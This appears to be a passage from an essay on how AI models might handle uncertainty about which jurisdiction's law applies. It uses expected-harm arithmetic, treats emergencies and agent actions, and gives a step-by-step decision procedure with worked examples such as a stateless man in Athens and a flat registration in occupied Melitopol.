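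Suppose that 2 per cent of the people who ask for such an essay are in Thailand, and that, as before, wrongly refusing does an illustrative 3 units of harm and wrongly helping does 10. The expected harm per request is 0.98 × 3 = 2.94 if the model refuses everyone and 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 if it helps everyone. Refusing everyone would be better only if wrongly helping did more than 147 units of harm, or more than 49 times as much as wrongly refusing.

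A long prison sentence could well be that serious. The model can address that risk without refusing everyone by writing the essay and adding a sentence warning that publishing it in Thailand is a crime. The warning takes the student in Manchester a few seconds to read, and someone in Bangkok can use it to decide whether to publish.

This doesn't solve the company's problem if Thai law also forbids it from supplying the essay there. The company might then have to block such essays for users it can tell are in Thailand, and flag the omission, as OpenAI's spec requires. It still has no reason to apply the restriction to users who are probably somewhere else.

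### When users lie, or can't safely answer

A user can claim to be in New York to get instructions that a model would withhold in California, and the model usually can't check. For call recording, a false claim matters little, because the instructions are easy to find elsewhere and the user has now seen that the law depends on the place. It matters much more for information that could help someone kill people. A model should never give that kind of help because of a claimed location, and a harm-based rule can exclude it everywhere.

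People usually have even less to gain from lying about their status. Pretending to be stateless, for example, doesn't change which recording law applies. Claiming to have a residence permit can change the answer, but a chatbot that is only explaining the rules can say what permit holders may do without checking whether the user has one. An official who grants a benefit based on the permit will have to see it.

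Asking users where they are can put some of them in danger. In occupied territory, for example, a chat that names a person's town and legal problem could be used as evidence against them. A model can reduce this risk by giving the answer under each law that might apply, so that users can read the relevant part without revealing their location. If it has to ask, it should ask only for the detail it needs to work out which law applies, such as a country rather than a street address.

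Wang and Suresh also point out that frequent requests for clarification may burden newcomers and international students, who often don't know the terms for the institutions they are dealing with. OpenAI tells its models to avoid unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions. A good question is therefore short and about a fact the user knows. "Which city is the flat in?" is much easier to answer than "Which jurisdiction governs your tenancy?" Once the user has answered, the model shouldn't ask again in the same conversation.

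### Emergencies

Suppose a user writes that a friend has taken heroin and is barely breathing, and asks whether the police will arrest them both if they call an ambulance. Canada protects callers from charges of simple drug possession, but many countries offer no such protection. A model that first asked which country the user was in could waste minutes in which the friend might be saved.

The model should tell the user to call an ambulance now and explain how to keep their friend breathing until it arrives. This advice is right whichever law applies. The model can add that some places protect callers from prosecution, and ask where the user is once help is on the way. OpenAI's commitment to providing safety-critical information supports giving the emergency advice first.

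Emergencies can also justify breaking a rule the model does know. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never exceeds the speed limit, even when someone needs urgent medical help. Many legal systems excuse some minor offences committed to prevent a greater harm, so a model that treated every rule as absolute could be stricter than the law.

### Why acting requires more certainty than informing

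A user who gets legal information from a chatbot can notice a mistake, check another source or decide to do nothing, but when an agent signs a lease, pays a fee or files a claim, the consequences may begin before the user has read anything. An answer can also cover several possibilities, which an action usually can't. For example, a chatbot can explain two countries' filing deadlines, but an agent has to choose a court to file in.

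Suppose the tenant's assistant places and records the call itself, instead of explaining how to record it. The harm from wrongly recording might then be 100 instead of 10, because nobody has a chance to reconsider before the illegal recording is made, and the provider may share the blame. By the formula above, the assistant would need to be 99 per cent confident that recording is legal to go ahead without asking.

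Asking may not be enough either. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the user is in place A, and one in ten users in B gives a false answer, asking has an expected loss of 1 + (0.2 × 0.1 × 100) = 3, while refusing to make the recording still has an expected loss of 2.4. With these figures, an agent that can't check the user's answer should decline to record the call, but it can still explain the law in both places.

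An agent often has a safer option than completing the task or refusing it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help unsubscribing from newsletters and deleting old promotional emails. The model should show the user the list of newsletters before unsubscribing, and offer to archive the emails instead of deleting them so that the user can recover them. The legal equivalent is to prepare a tax return and let the user submit it, or to draft a contract without signing it.

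Courts also require more certainty as the consequences become more serious. Lady Brownlie could start her case by relying on a presumption about Egyptian law, but she might have needed more to win it. An agent could similarly state an assumption about which country's law applies and rely on it while gathering documents, then confirm the country before filing them.

For the hardest cases, O'Keefe's earlier post *Law-Following AI 1* proposes that an AI system should recognise when it faces too much legal uncertainty and consult a "Counselor", which could be a human lawyer or, eventually, an automated legal expert. A lawyer could help an agent that doesn't know whether a contract is valid in Somaliland. But if the agent only needs to know which city the user lives in, asking the user is quicker and cheaper.

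### A short decision procedure

A model could take the following steps when the applicable law is uncertain:

1. If someone is in immediate danger, give the help that is right everywhere before dealing with the law.
2. Decline anything that would be seriously harmful or help to persecute people, wherever the user is.
3. Identify the fact that connects this question to a law, such as where the user is, where a flat is or where a plane will land. Use anything the user has already said about it.
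4. If all the plausible laws give the same answer, give that answer.
5. If they differ, explain each rule when there are only a few. Otherwise, ask for the missing fact, unless answering could endanger the user. If one place is very likely and a mistake would be cheap, name that place and answer for it.
6. If two authorities claim the place, explain both sets of rules, starting with the one that officials there enforce.
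7. Before taking an action, confirm the place and the action with the user. If a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, get better evidence or leave the final step to the user.

Suppose a man writes that he is stateless and asks whether a bank can refuse him an account. There are too many possible countries to list, so the assistant asks where he lives. He answers Athens. EU law gives people living legally in the EU a right to a basic payment account, whatever their nationality. The right also covers asylum seekers, and people without a residence permit whom the authorities can't expel for legal or practical reasons. The bank still has to check his identity and can refuse him under the rules against money laundering, so the assistant should next ask which papers he has.

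An American at Los Angeles airport asks whether he can take his Adderall with him. His connection, payment card and prescription all point to the United States, where he may carry it. But the answer depends on his destination, so the assistant should ask where he is flying. If he is flying to Tokyo, he could be arrested on arrival, because Japan bans medicines that contain amphetamine, even for visitors with a prescription. If he writes that he is about to board, the assistant should skip the question and warn him about Japan and other countries with similar bans.

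A woman in Melitopol asks an agent to register her flat with the Russian-run authorities. She has named the city, so the agent needn't ask where she is. It should first tell her what officials there could do if she doesn't register. Occupation authorities in Ukraine have seized homes that they classed as ownerless, including some whose owners hadn't registered them under Russian law. The agent should then explain that Ukraine doesn't recognise the occupier's property decisions, so Russian registration doesn't replace her Ukrainian title.

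Filing the form would disclose her personal details to the occupation authorities, and the agent couldn't undo that. The agent should prepare the form, show her what it would disclose, and let her decide whether to submit it. Whatever she decides, she should keep her Ukrainian title documents and ask someone she trusts outside the occupied area to hold copies.
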